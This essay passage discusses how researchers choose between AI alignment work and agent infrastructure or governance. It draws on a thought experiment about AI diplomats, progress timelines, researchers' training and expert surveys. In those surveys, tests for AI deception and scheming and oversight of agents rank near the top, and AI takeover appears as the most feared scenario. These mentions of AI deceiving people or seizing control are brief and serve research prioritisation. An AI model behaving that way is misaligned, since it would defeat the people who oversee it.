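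Duvenaud asks whether collective action problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, which may be the most important question behind this disagreement. He imagines countries in an arms race that each employ a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a treaty or compete to make threats they can't withdraw. A country with a weaker diplomat might refuse any complicated deal for fear of losing out later. If smarter parties find it easier to cooperate, a researcher should align the diplomats and leave the treaty to them. If cooperation gets harder, somebody needs to build ways for the diplomats to make and check promises before they start negotiating.

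The expected speed of AI progress matters too, though more for choosing which infrastructure to work on than for choosing between infrastructure and alignment. An ID system that takes five years to reach most banks and websites would be too late if dangerous systems arrive in two years, but would be in place five years early if they arrive in ten. Rules for logs inside one AI company could start within months, so they are worth having in either case. Critch thought his own argument held whether AI progressed slowly or quickly.

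A researcher's training probably explains as much as either. Hadfield designs legal and regulatory systems, her co-author Leo Wu studied economics and sociology, and Weil is a law professor. They rarely have to choose between agent IDs and interpretability. Even a lawyer who considers AI takeover four times as important as every other danger should work on liability if she would get ten times as much done there. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who joined the 2021 discussion, guessed that alignment was the better topic for technical researchers in general. But he thought that, for any one person, it mattered more which topic interested them, and Critch strongly agreed.

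Training doesn't determine what researchers choose to work on, however. Chan studied mathematics and machine learning before he moved to an AI governance institute. Training can shape fears as well as skills, since someone who spends all day looking inside models may notice the ways a model can deceive and think less about what happens to courts. This makes it hard to tell from people's careers whether skills or fears explain their choices.

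### What surveys of priorities show

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with safety researchers before the current wave of agents, reports that the most common disaster scenario they described was takeover by unaligned AI. Some interviewees rejected the assumptions behind that scenario, and some emphasised instability, extreme inequality, gradual disempowerment and the collapse of institutions.

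For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical topics, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each chose the fields they knew and rated topics from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant that solving the problem would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. Tractability meant that an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. Each topic's score, out of 25, was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability.

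Tests for deception, scheming and related abilities ranked third with a score of 20.19, and oversight and monitoring of agents ranked fourth with 19.70. The topic closest to the fear of takeover therefore scored almost the same as the one closest to agent infrastructure. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a summary by the institute that ran the study, adds that every topic on interactions between several agents ranked in the top 30.

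The order shouldn't carry much weight. Only four people rated the tests for scheming, and if one of them had given an importance score of 3 instead of 5, the topic would have scored 18.06 and fallen below agent oversight. O'Brien and colleagues also found many of their experts by inviting people who had written leading papers on each topic, and those people probably think well of it. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one topic as both important and tractable.

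The survey's design also leaves out much of what divides the two camps. It counts both a disaster that kills 101 people and one that kills everyone as severe harm. The scores ignore how many others are working on a topic, so they can't reflect the argument that industry will do the work anyway. O'Brien and colleagues also excluded governance and policy work, including liability and most rules on reporting incidents.

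Expert ratings of a wider range of risks don't clearly favour either camp's concern. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks on the assumption that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. They still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10 per cent for dangerous capabilities, for the centralisation of power, and for inequality and unemployment. The last two are close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but a high rating is little evidence of whether an agent ID would reduce the danger.

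O'Brien and colleagues' respondents rated eight topics as highly important but too hard for $10 million and two years, which is a warning to anyone planning a single year of work. Several of the topics were engineering jobs, such as access control and supply chain security. They concern the security of AI systems more than agent IDs, but a system for tracing agents across companies would face a similar problem. One researcher can build the prototype in a year, but she would then have to persuade vendors to use it.
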